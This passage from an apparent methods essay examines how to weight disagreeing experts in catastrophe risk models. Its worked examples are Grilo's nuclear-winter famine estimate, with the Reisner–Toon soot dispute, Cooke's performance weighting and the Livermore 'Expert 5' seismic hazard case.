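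Suppose each member of the invented panel has a standard deviation equal to their own estimate of R. Differences between the experts' means then make up 39% of the total variance, which is the share that finding out who is right would remove on average. The experts' own uncertainty makes up the other 61%. Lund's distribution accounts for 98% of that 61%, because variance grows with the square of the estimate. Under arithmetic pooling, the expert with the highest estimate can therefore dominate the variance as well as the mean.

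Borgonovo and his co-authors demonstrate the formula on a standard test function, sin(x₁)(1 + 0.1x₃⁴) + 7 sin²(x₂), with three possible distributions for the inputs. The table shows the share of the variance due to each input alone and to the interaction between x₁ and x₃:

| Distribution of every input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ with x₃ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −π to π | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.24 | 13.84 |
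| Standard normal | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.06 | 7.05 |
| Uniform, 0 to π | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 10.32 |

With equal weights on the three distributions, the average of their variances is 10.41 and the variance of their means is 1.03, for a total of 11.44. Disagreement about the mean contributes only 9% of that total, yet the indices vary widely. In the first two rows x₃ has no effect by itself, but in the third it explains a quarter of the variance.

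Borgonovo and colleagues call an input robustly the most important if its lowest index under any distribution is higher than every other input's highest. By this test x₂ is robustly the most important, since its lowest index is 0.44 and the highest index of any other input is 0.31. They also describe x₃ as robustly the least important, but this is inconsistent with the third row of their table, where x₃ has an index of 0.26 and x₁ only 0.08.

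Such changes of rank also occur in practical models. In *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, Paleari and Confalonieri (2016) repeatedly varied the input distributions of a rice-growing model, based on the variation in published values, and recalculated the Sobol indices each time. Borgonovo and his co-authors report that the choice of distribution changed which input ranked first in 22% of cases. That figure applies to only one model, but rival schools of experts may differ by more than values resampled from one literature, so an analyst should expect the problem in catastrophe models too.

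Mixing experts also makes the inputs dependent, even if every expert treats them as independent. In the invented panel, high values of b and c tend to occur together because both come from Lund. This covariance is also why pooling the inputs gives a different answer from pooling the results, and it means that the mixture's sensitivity indices are no longer simple shares of the variance. Geometric pooling of whole distributions avoids the problem because it keeps independent inputs independent.

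*Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures* (Borgonovo, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to calculate sensitivity indices when experts disagree. The analyst can calculate them separately for each expert, which keeps them easy to interpret but gives several rankings, or once for the mixture, using methods for dependent inputs. It is better to start with the separate calculations. If the same parameter ranks first under every expert's distributions, the choice of weights doesn't affect which dispute to study, at least for reducing each expert's own uncertainty.

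### Weighting experts by performance

Equal weighting ignores the possibility that some experts are better than others. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the best-known form of performance weighting, the analyst first tests the experts with calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert typically gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every question, and the analyst calculates two scores.

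The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, measures whether the true answers fall where the expert said they would. Of all the true answers, 5% should be below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. If pᵢ are these expected shares and sᵢ the actual shares over N questions, the score is

P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

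where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, this is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On ten questions, an expert with one answer below the range, one above it and four in each middle band scores 0.83. An expert with three below, three above and two in each middle band scores 0.002.

The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat spread over the whole range of answers, so narrow ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights, which prevents experts from gaining weight just by giving narrow ranges. In the 33 panels, the best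 expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 panels were statistically accurate. Testing experts this way takes extra work because somebody has to find good calibration questions, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding.

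### Performance weights on new questions

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of the first 45 studies, but notes that the comparison used performance weighting's own score and the same questions that had set the weights. Performance weighting should do well on those questions because it chooses its weights to fit their answers.

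A fairer test leaves out some of the questions when setting the weights. Colson and Cooke review several such tests. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found that performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts deserve equal weight. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 68% chance of being heads. Removing a head instead gives it a 68% chance of being tails. The objection is sound, although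 the distortion is smaller when removing a question changes the weights less.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen less than 0.1% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Its combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. Cooke invented the method, but the data and the test are open to other researchers.

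Performance weighting scored higher on the hidden questions because its distributions were narrower, though somewhat less accurate. They were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only 75% as high. This matters for catastrophe models because the trade is good for an engineer who needs a usable estimate but worse for someone whose decision depends on the tail. Performance weighting also scored lower than equal weighting on some panels, including one on ice sheets, where its score was 0.88 times that of equal weighting.

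Concentrating the weights too much may be part of the trouble. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts who answered 20 calibration questions and then 40 new ones. When the analyst optimised the cut-off, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and the pool did little or no better than equal weighting on the new questions. Without optimisation, the pool's error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weighting. Optimisation did improve the scores on the 33 real panels, but Colson and Cooke measured that gain on the same questions used to set the weights.

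Equal weighting remains a reasonable alternative. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites three studies in which it performed similarly to other weightings or only slightly worse. It also needs no calibration questions, so nobody can manipulate the weights through the choice of questions.

### Test questions and unprecedented events

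All this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely observe the quantities an expert panel was set up to estimate, so they test the method on calibration questions. The gap between the calibration questions and the target is even wider for an unprecedented catastrophe, because the questions concern events that do happen.

The argument for still using the scores is that knowing the limits of one's knowledge may be a general skill. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the truth six times in ten on familiar questions, we have reason to distrust their ranges on unfamiliar ones. This argument is better for excluding bad judges than for identifying good ones. It is also weaker when performance depends much more on the question than on the expert, as in the 2018 ice-sheet panel that Nane and Cooke analysed.

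A short test also reveals almost nothing about extreme probabilities. Suppose an expert claims there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the truth exceeds their upper limit on any question, but the real chance is 1 in 100. Over ten independent questions, this expert has a 90% chance of a perfect record, and an expert whose claim is correct has a 99% chance. A perfect record therefore hardly distinguishes the two, although their chances of a miss differ tenfold and catastrophe models depend on probabilities this small. Even over 300 questions, the overconfident expert would miss only three on average.

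Performance weights are easier to defend for individual steps of a model that have precedents. In the influenza dispute, an analyst could ask experts how often workers at other laboratories had noticed their infections, check the answers against records, and use the scores to weight the experts' estimates of the quarantine factor. Good scores on those questions would not qualify anyone to estimate how many people a new pandemic strain would kill. For steps without precedents, the analyst can still include performance weights in the sweep alongside equal and full weights. If the decision changes only under performance weights, it depends on whether skill at the test questions carries over to those steps, which is also disputed.

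## Worked example: famine deaths after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could starve people who live far from any explosion. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests around the world. Two groups of American scientists disagree about how much soot would rise that high. In 2023 Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters writing in a personal capacity, combined their views in a model short enough to rebuild by hand.

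### Grilo's model

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detonations in a large nuclear war | 2,090 | forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site |
| Share aimed at cities | 21.5% | Metaculus |
| Explosive yield of each | 189 kilotons | average of the US stockpile |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere per kiloton | 0.00026 Tg | papers by both groups |
| Share of humanity that starves | 4.43% | a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues |
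| World population in 2037 | 8.86 billion | Metaculus |

The first four factors multiply to 22.1 teragrams (Tg) of soot, or 22.1 million tonnes. The last two give 392 million deaths. Detonations away from cities add no soot in the model, because Grilo thought their targets held too little fuel for any soot to reach the stratosphere.

A large war here means at least 1,070 detonations. Fewer would produce less than 11.3 Tg of soot, and Grilo assumes that the resulting change in climate would starve nobody. He puts the chance of a large war before 2050 at 3.3%, based on a 32% chance of any nuclear attack and a 10.3% chance that it grows this big. Multiplying the 3.3% by the 392 million famine deaths expected if a large war happens gives 12.9 million expected deaths. This excludes deaths from the explosions and from famine caused by wrecked infrastructure.

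Grilo based the death rate on the work of Xia and colleagues, who simulated the climate after six injections of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and used the results in models of crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year, at 1,911 kilocalories a day, if international food trade stopped. Grilo adjusted their figures to include trade. He also assumed that people would eat all the grain now fed to livestock and that households would waste nothing. He doubted that the world would respond this well, but expected these optimistic assumptions to offset pessimistic ones, such as the absence of foreign aid and new food sources.

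On these assumptions, 0.7% of people starve at 16 Tg and 9.8% at 27 Tg. Grilo interpolated linearly between these points. He also thought that Xia's climate model kept soot in the air for too long, so he treated his 22.1 Tg as equivalent to about 20.5 Tg in that model and estimated that 4.43% of people would starve.

### The dispute over soot

Alan Robock at Rutgers University, Brian Toon at the University of Colorado and their colleagues assume that 1.6% of the mass of fuel in the burned area becomes soot. Rain removes 20% of the soot as the smoke rises and another 10% to 15% soon afterwards. Sunlight heats the remaining dark particles and lifts them above the rain, so about 70% of the soot reaches the stratosphere.

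Forest fires provide good evidence for the lifting. Smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 entered the lower stratosphere and then climbed for weeks as the sun warmed it. The 20% figure has weaker support. It comes from a 1990 paper that cited current data, but Grilo could not find any discussion of those data in the paper. He estimated 44% from the ratio of smoke to carbon monoxide near fires and in the stratosphere. Toon kept to 20%. The higher figure would cut the share that reaches the stratosphere from 70% to 49%, a small change compared with the rest of the dispute.

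In a 2018 paper, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. After 40 simulated minutes, the fires had produced 3.69 Tg of soot, but 3.46 Tg of it was below 12 kilometres, where rain could wash it out. When the group put the soot into a climate model, some of it continued to rise, and about 0.8 Tg stayed up long enough to affect the climate for years. They concluded that such a war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

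Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that the simulated city held too little fuel, about 1 gram per square centimetre. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, needs about 4. Reisner's group answered with two more simulations, at about 5 and 73 grams. The share of soot above 12 kilometres after 40 minutes was 5.5% in the first and 6.4% in the second, compared with 6.2% in one of the original runs. The amount above 12 kilometres rose from 0.2 Tg to 0.5 and 1.5 Tg because the fires made more soot. This is the best evidence for the Los Alamos position, since the fire with the most fuel was clearly a firestorm and still lifted about the same share.

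Robock also objected that the new simulations lasted only 40 minutes. The fires in Hamburg and Hiroshima burned for hours. Reisner's group replied that thin, quick-burning material produces most of the lift within half an hour, after which the fire runs short of oxygen and the heated air above it resists further rising. But in one of the original runs, the fires had made 32% more soot by 40 minutes than by 20, so it is not clear that they had finished producing it.

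The groups also disagree about the effect of moisture. Reisner simulated dry air. In moist air, rising vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Reisner's group accepted this but pointed out that condensation also makes rain, which may remove far more than 20% of the soot. In 2022 Tarshish and colleagues found that dry plumes were too cool, by a factor of two or more, to reach the stratosphere, while moist plumes reached it. Their model left out the removal of soot by rain, so the result casts doubt on the dry simulations but does not show that Toon's 20% is right.

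A third group, Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested the effect of the amount of fuel in 2020. Their main simulations used 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre. When they reduced this to 1 gram, the soot stayed low in the atmosphere, disappeared quickly and had no effect on the world's energy balance. Much of the dispute may therefore depend on how much there is to burn in a modern city.

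### What "the same weight" meant

Grilo inferred from the two groups' papers that each kiloton exploded over a city puts 0.0000315 Tg of soot into the stratosphere on Reisner's view and 0.00215 Tg on Toon's, which is 68 times as much. He gave the two values equal weight. He reported that putting full weight on Reisner's value instead would multiply estimated deaths by 0.121, while putting full weight on Toon's would multiply them by 8.27.

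| Weighting | Soot | Famine deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight on Reisner | 2.7 Tg | 47 million |
| Equal weights, geometric mean (Grilo's choice) | 22.1 Tg | 392 million |
| Equal weights, arithmetic mean | 93 Tg | 1.6 billion |
| Full weight on Toon | 183 Tg | 3.2 billion |

The deaths in this table are proportional to the soot, as in Grilo's own test. Grilo gave Toon and Reisner equal weight and took the geometric mean. An arithmetic mean with the same weights gives 4.2 times as many deaths, a bigger change than most of the physical arguments could produce. An arithmetic mean matches Grilo's published figure only with 11% of the weight on Toon and 89% on Reisner. Someone who thinks Toon has a one-in-four chance of being right should therefore expect more than twice as many deaths as Grilo does.

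Grilo defended his choice by treating the two values as random draws from a lognormal distribution, in which case their geometric mean estimates the median. He acknowledged that expected deaths depend on the distribution's mean. If the two values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is 2.28 times his figure. He rejected this correction because it depends so much on which percentiles the values are assumed to be. If they are instead the 25th and 75th, the mean is 16 times Toon's value, the higher of the two, which is absurd.

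That is a good reason to distrust a lognormal tail fitted to two points, but it doesn't justify using the median to estimate expected deaths. Grilo later commented that he should ideally have used the mean, which would roughly double the deaths, but he then withdrew the comment. The arithmetic mean suits this dispute better because the two groups hold competing accounts of the same mechanism.

### Where the 68-fold gap comes from

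Neither group published the values that Grilo compared, but Reisner's paper contains a direct comparison for its war of 100 small weapons. About 0.8 Tg of soot stayed in the atmosphere after the first rain when the soot was placed at the heights given by the fire simulation, and 3.4 Tg, or 4.25 times as much, stayed when it was distributed as in earlier work on Toon's side of the dispute.

Dividing by the total yield of 1,500 kilotons gives 0.00053 Tg per kiloton for Reisner and 0.0023 for the earlier work. Grilo's value for Toon, 0.00215, is close to the second of these. His value for Reisner is 17 times lower than the first, so nearly all the widening from 4.25 to 68 comes from his adjustments to Reisner's result:

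| Adjustment to Reisner's result | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raise the fuel from 1.3 to 22.1 grams per square centimetre | multiply by 3.3 |
| Allow for rubble, which reduces burning | multiply by 0.86 |
| Assume that 2.13% of the burned fuel becomes soot | multiply by 0.0213 |

The last adjustment has a sound basis. Reisner's group wrote that its model overestimates the soot from burned fuel by a factor of 10 to 100, and Grilo's correction, a factor of 47, falls within that range. Toon's calculation already uses a realistic soot yield and needs no such correction. But correcting by a factor of 10 would shrink the gap between the two views to a factor of about 15, and correcting by 100 would widen it to about 145. The size of the gap in Grilo's model therefore depends heavily on the correction chosen for a known fault in the Reisner group's model.

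The fourfold gap mostly reflects how high the soot rises, while the 68-fold gap also includes how much soot the fires produce. This is because Reisner's fires happened to produce about as much soot as earlier studies had assumed. If the groups disagreed only fourfold, putting full weight on either group would change Grilo's estimate of deaths by a factor of about two, and switching from a geometric to an arithmetic mean would raise it by only 27%.

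The fuel adjustment affects the Toon side more. Toon's scenario of 4,400 detonations implies about 2.9 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Grilo raised this to 22.1 and increased the soot in proportion, which took the amount in the stratosphere from the roughly 150 Tg that Toon's group associates with such a war to 945 Tg. He went higher because a war with fewer detonations would hit the densest districts and leave out the sparser ones. But 22.1 is probably too high. It appears to be a slip for 21.1, the figure his own calculation gives, though correcting it changes the soot by only about 3%.

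The weights behind the fuel figure are a bigger problem. Grilo averaged the fuel loads of cities in five countries, assuming that each country launches the same number of weapons. Indian cities, with 28 grams of fuel per square centimetre, get 58% of the weight, while American cities have 9 grams and Russian cities 13. According to Xia and colleagues, the United States, its allies and Russia own more than 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, so a war with 2,090 detonations would mostly use their weapons. A fuel load of 11 grams, midway between the American and Russian figures, would halve the value inferred from Toon.

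An analyst can check that value against two scenarios that Xia and colleagues took from Toon's group. In the first, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each (50,000 kilotons in total) hit cities and produce 47 Tg of soot. In the second, 4,400 such weapons (440,000 kilotons) produce 150 Tg. Grilo's war has 449 detonations on cities, with a total yield of 85,000 kilotons. Interpolating between the two scenarios gives about 60 Tg for that yield, a third of the 183 Tg that Grilo's model produces with full weight on Toon. The value represents Toon's estimates fairly for a small war but is much too high for a large one.

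### From soot to deaths

Multiplying deaths by 0.121 or 8.27 is correct only if deaths stay proportional to soot, which can be tested with Xia and colleagues' results. The middle column below shows the share of people without food in the second year if food trade stops and people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The last column shows the share if people eat all of the livestock grain, waste nothing and share food equally across the world.

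| Soot | Without food, no trade | Enough food if shared equally? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 4% | yes |
| 16 Tg | 14% | yes |
| 27 Tg | 21% | yes |
| 37 Tg | 31% | yes |
| 47 Tg | 37% | yes |
| 150 Tg | 80% | no |

Without trade, an average of 50 to 60 million people go hungry per teragram of soot up to 47 Tg, so the number of hungry people is roughly proportional to the amount of soot. By 150 Tg the average has fallen to 36 million per teragram, because few people still have enough to eat.

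Grilo's own curve is zero up to 11.3 Tg of soot and then rises steeply, so deaths are not proportional to soot. Giving Reisner full weight puts the soot at 2.7 Tg, far below that threshold, so on this curve nobody would starve because of the change in climate. The published factor of 0.121 nevertheless gives 47 million deaths.

At the other end, 183 Tg is beyond anything that Xia and colleagues studied. Extending Grilo's line that far gives an impossible death toll of 128% of humanity. The factor of 8.27 gives 37%, but that is less than half of the 80% that Xia and colleagues found at 150 Tg without trade. Trade could not bring deaths down to 37%, because at 150 Tg the world's food calories fall by 71% even if people eat half of the livestock grain and everything that households now waste. From a 2010 supply of 2,855 kilocalories a day, that leaves at most about 820 per person, enough to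 keep 43% of people alive if the rest got nothing. On these assumptions, full weight on the inferred Toon value therefore implies at least 5 billion deaths rather than 3.2 billion.

The two errors at the top of the range partly cancel. If Toon's view implies about 60 Tg, Grilo's line gives a death rate of about a third, or 3 billion people, which is close to his published figure. Nothing cancels at the bottom of the range, and the weight test should have given roughly zero there.

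### Soot against food

Soot is only one of the disputed links in the chain. Grilo also gave ranges for the number of detonations, their yield, and the death rate at a fixed amount of soot. He expressed each as a ratio between a high and a low value and treated them all as lognormal. In a product of independent lognormal factors, each factor's share of the variance of the logarithm is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its ratio, so an analyst can rank them on a pocket calculator:

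| Factor | High value ÷ low value | Share of variance | Share if the soot ratio is 4.25 | Share if the death-rate ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of detonations | 3.7 | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Yield | 4.4 | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Soot per kiloton | 68 | 42% | 8% | 66% |
| Death rate at a given amount of soot | 100 | 49% | 78% | 20% |

Soot therefore comes second on Grilo's own ranges, just behind the death rate, which depends mainly on how societies respond. This order is fragile because the ratio of 100 for the death rate is a guess that Grilo says came "out of thin air", and the ratio of 68 is his inference. The number of weapons and their yield matter much less in every column, but these shares apply to a war that is already large and exclude the chance that it happens.

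David Denkenberger, who studies emergency food supplies, challenged the death rate in comments on the model. He expected a war to disrupt trade in fertiliser, fuel and machinery as well as food, and thought that 25% of humanity might starve without better preparation. Grilo found a similar figure in Xia's results for 22 Tg of soot with no trade and no adaptation, equivalent to 2.2 billion deaths, compared with his own estimate of 392 million. Grilo calculated that a total loss of food trade alone would raise the death rate to 9.4%, and that losing half of food trade, with only half of that loss due to the climate, would raise the rate to 5.7%.

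Denkenberger also found a flaw in how Grilo adjusted Xia's figures to include trade. Xia and colleagues estimated that if trade stopped today, with no soot, domestic food could support 94.8% of people. Grilo divided Xia's figures by this number to remove the effect of lost trade. But the 94.8% assumes that livestock still eat their usual grain, while the figures he divided assume that people eat it. Because of this mismatch, his method would give a negative number of deaths at 5 Tg of soot. His results don't show this because his threshold sets deaths to zero at low levels of soot. Grilo agreed that he was underestimating deaths at those levels but expected the effect to be small.

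He later concluded that he might have erred in the opposite direction, because he had overlooked Xia and colleagues' finding that equal sharing, with no waste and no grain for livestock, could feed everyone even at 47 Tg. His curve has starvation beginning at 11.3 Tg because food is shared unequally, and he came to think that this exaggerated the harm from inequality. At 22 Tg of soot, informed views of the food response therefore imply anything from almost no deaths to more than 2 billion.

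The two disputes interact strongly. At Reisner's 2.7 Tg the world has plenty of food, and at 150 Tg it doesn't have nearly enough, however well people share it. Between about 16 and 47 Tg, anywhere from nobody to more than a third of humanity starves, depending on the response. For someone unsure which group is right, soot is the main dispute, because it determines whether the response can matter. For someone already convinced that the soot would be in the tens of teragrams, the dispute over food matters more.

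### Firestorms either form or do not

Michael Hinge, who had published a separate analysis of nuclear winter, objected to averaging the two views. An intermediate amount of soot per kiloton may not match any real fire, because a city either burns in a firestorm that drives smoke into the stratosphere or it doesn't. Of the two atomic bombings in 1945, only Hiroshima's caused a firestorm. Hinge argued that if half of attacks on cities caused firestorms, the danger would remain serious even with less fuel than Toon's group assumes.

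On this view the weights belong on the physical question. If a share q of city detonations causes firestorms that loft soot as Toon expects, and the rest behave as Reisner expects, the average soot per kiloton is

q × 0.00215 + (1 − q) × 0.0000315

This is an arithmetic mean, but q is now a frequency that fire researchers could estimate. Grilo's 22.1 Tg corresponds to firestorms in 11% of attacks, and firestorms in half of them would give 93 Tg.

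Grilo replied that Hinge's argument only works if Toon is right about firestorms. Reisner's simulation with the most fuel did produce a firestorm, but it lifted no larger a share of the soot than the others did. The reply is fair, and it separates the question of how often firestorms form from whether they carry most of their soot into the stratosphere. An expert could easily believe that firestorms form often but leave most of their soot below the stratosphere, so giving each group a single weight loses information.

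The two questions also lead to different death tolls. If 11% of the fires in a war loft their soot, the total is about 22 Tg and Grilo's curve gives 392 million deaths. If instead there is an 11% chance that Toon is right about every fire, the war has an 11% chance of producing 183 Tg and an 89% chance of producing 2.7 Tg. The expected soot is the same, but expected deaths rise to at least 540 million, using the minimum of 5 billion deaths at the high soot level. In the second case there is also an 89% chance that nobody starves because of the change in climate. An analyst should therefore average over the fires before calculating deaths, but calculate deaths under each theory before averaging over the theories.

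### Whether the soot dispute changes a decision

Grilo used his estimate to judge spending on foods that could be produced in a darkened world, such as seaweed. Taking costs and success rates from a 2016 paper by Denkenberger, he calculated that planning, research and development would save a life for about $29. The top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000.

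That margin is so wide that the soot dispute seems irrelevant. Giving Reisner full weight, with the factor of 0.121, raises the cost to $237 per life saved, which is still 21 times more cost-effective than the charities. The comparison would reverse only if the soot were less than 1/174 of Grilo's estimate.

But Grilo thought the success rates were about 100 times too optimistic. With that correction, the food programme costs about $2,900 per life saved, and the charities become the better option if deaths fall below 57% of his estimate. Giving Reisner full weight raises the cost to about $24,000 per life, much worse than the charities, while giving Toon full weight lowers it to about $350. Whether the soot dispute matters to the comparison therefore depends on how confident we are in the food programme.

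The form of the death curve can also reverse the choice. If Grilo's threshold is real and Reisner is right, nobody starves because of the change in climate, and preparing for a nuclear famine saves no lives, however much is spent. The proportional factor of 0.121 does not allow for this possibility. Preparation might still save lives after a volcanic eruption or a crop disease, which Grilo's calculation leaves out.

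### The National Academies report

In its defence legislation for 2021, the US Congress asked for an independent review of the science. The National Academies' review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), covers each step from detonations to social consequences, except radioactive fallout. The committee did no quantitative modelling of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. Its review therefore gives no death toll that could replace Grilo's and doesn't settle how much weight each group deserves.

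The groups can differ so much because, according to the National Academies, reasonable assumptions about how smoke behaves can lead to vastly different outcomes for the same war. The National Academies consider climate simulations relatively robust, but find that researchers know little about the fuel in cities and that estimates of soot emissions are highly uncertain. Models of how fires start and spread are often too poor to predict the height of the smoke. The removal of soot by rain, on which Reisner and Toon disagree, remains a major unknown.

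The committee also questioned inputs that critics of both groups tend not to dispute. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, but the committee considers about half more plausible. It also expects military planners to favour targets outside cities. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, almost the same as Grilo's 2,090, so the number of detonations in his model looks reasonable, although the amount of soot they would produce is in doubt.

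The National Academies recommend that several teams run their models on common scenarios and compare the results. They also want climate modellers to vary the amount, height and properties of the soot together across their full plausible ranges. This would be a global sensitivity analysis, which Grilo's model lacks. The committee declined to rank its recommendations by urgency, but said that uncertainty is greatest in fires and their emissions, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. These are broadly the two factors that dominate Grilo's model.

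## When one expert moves the average: earthquakes and ice sheets

In the nuclear famine model, the weight given to one group of scientists could change the estimated death toll by a large factor. In the 1980s one expert had a similar influence on estimates of earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants. The US Geological Survey had reconsidered whether an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, could happen elsewhere along the east coast, and it alerted the NRC. Two large studies followed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, estimated the hazard at 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, covered most of the same sites.

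The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, according to the National Research Council's *Introduction* to a 1997 review of the subject. But Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The disagreement hardly mattered for deciding which plants to inspect first, since that depends only on the order, but it mattered a great deal for deciding whether a particular plant was strong enough.

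### Hazard curves and logic trees

A hazard curve shows how often the shaking at a site will exceed each level. The usual measure is peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. For each source of earthquakes, such as a fault or a wider zone, the analyst estimates an annual rate νᵢ and the chance that an earthquake there shakes the site harder than some level x. The expected number of times a year that shaking exceeds x is then

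λ(x) = Σ νᵢ × P(shaking > x, given an earthquake from source i)

The probability comes from a ground-motion model, a formula that predicts shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and distance and allows for random scatter. Engineers usually choose a frequency, such as once in 10,000 years, and design for the shaking that the curve gives at that frequency.

Experts disagree about where the seismic sources are, how often they produce earthquakes, how large those earthquakes can be and which ground-motion model to use. A logic tree has a fork for each disagreement and a weighted branch for each option. Each path through the tree produces one hazard curve. A path with a source map weighted 0.5, a maximum magnitude weighted 0.4 and a ground-motion model weighted 0.2 has a combined weight of 0.04. The analyst can use the curves from all the paths to draw the weighted mean, the median and other percentiles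 at every level of shaking.

Livermore questioned its experts individually, with separate procedures for earthquake sources and ground motion. EPRI grouped its earthquake-source experts into teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

### Expert 5

One of Livermore's ground-motion specialists appears in the documents only as Expert 5. His model could dominate the upper percentiles of Livermore's results, especially at sites on rock, according to the US Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992).

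In a hypothetical example of one expert moving the average, five experts with equal weights estimate how many times in 100,000 years the shaking at a site will exceed 0.2 g. Four of them say 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fifth says 40.

| Exceedances per 100,000 years | With the fifth expert | Without the fifth expert |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 10 | 2.5 |
| 85th percentile | 40 | 4 |

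The fifth expert has 20% of the weight, and only 15% of the weight lies above the 85th percentile, so this expert's estimate alone determines that percentile. It also accounts for four fifths of the mean but barely changes the median.

The two real studies had the same pattern. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI* (Cornell, 1991) found that the median hazard curves from Livermore (LLNL) and EPRI were quite similar at some 70 sites. The means could still differ greatly because Livermore's estimates had a wider spread. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is 3.3 times the median if the 85th percentile is 5 times the median, and nearly 12 times the median if the 85th percentile is 10 times the median.

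Expert 5 explained only part of the gap. In *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*, Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy compared the two studies for Livermore and traced the gap to three choices. The studies used different ground-motion models and different minimum earthquake magnitudes, and only Livermore corrected for local soil and rock. The National Research Council points out that this explains why the answers differed but not why competent analysts chose such different inputs. DOE thought that EPRI's three ground-motion models might understate the uncertainty, so EPRI's range may also have been too narrow.

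### Whether to keep him

DOE needed a rule for its own nuclear sites while the dispute continued. In December 1992 it issued a standard, *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (amended 1996). DOE intended the standard to last about two years but did not cancel it until October 2001.

An early draft of the standard left Expert 5 out, a later one included him, and the final version left him out again. A reviewer of the later draft wrote that including him raised the design acceleration by about 25% to 40%, in a comment printed with the standard (DOE, 1992). This increase is smaller than his dominance of the upper percentiles might suggest, because the draft did not use the raw mean and because a change in acceleration corresponds to a larger change in frequency. If doubling the acceleration makes an exceedance four times rarer, a rise of 25% to 40% in the design acceleration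 corresponds to a hazard 1.6 to 2 times as high.

DOE included Expert 5 out of caution, because the higher figures would make engineering assessments more stable while researchers spent another 18 months to two years settling the dispute. If an assessment then called for major upgrades to an existing building, the engineers would repeat it without him. The reviewer objected that engineers add a little caution at every step, and that these margins can accumulate until the final demands on a building are two or three times too high, or more. The reviewer wanted unbiased inputs, followed by a test of whether changing them altered the conclusion.

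The reviewer was right about where to put the caution, because a margin hidden in an input is hard to see, and nobody can tell later whether the value was an estimate or a precaution. A better reason for keeping Expert 5 is that Livermore chose him as a qualified specialist before anyone saw his answers. Removing an expert because of his answers invites suspicion that the analyst wanted a lower number.

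There were also specific objections to his model. He had used ground-motion data from the western United States to build a model for the east, working from intensity, a scale based on the effects of shaking. Martin McCann and Robin McGuire questioned his assumptions and methods, and how well his model fitted the existing eastern strong-motion records compared with the models other experts had chosen. These objections are better grounds for exclusion than the size of his estimates, because other people can check them.

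Expert 5 later changed his model, according to DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992). His revision counts against the original version. DOE also reported preliminary new results for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, in which the mean hazard at 0.20 g was lower by a factor of about 8. Only part of that drop can be due to his revision, because the source experts had also narrowed their ranges, the ground-motion experts had reconsidered how much random scatter to include, and DOE expected his revision to matter more at rock sites. Livermore later questioned its experts again for all 69 sites, and Sobel (1994) published the revised estimates for the NRC.

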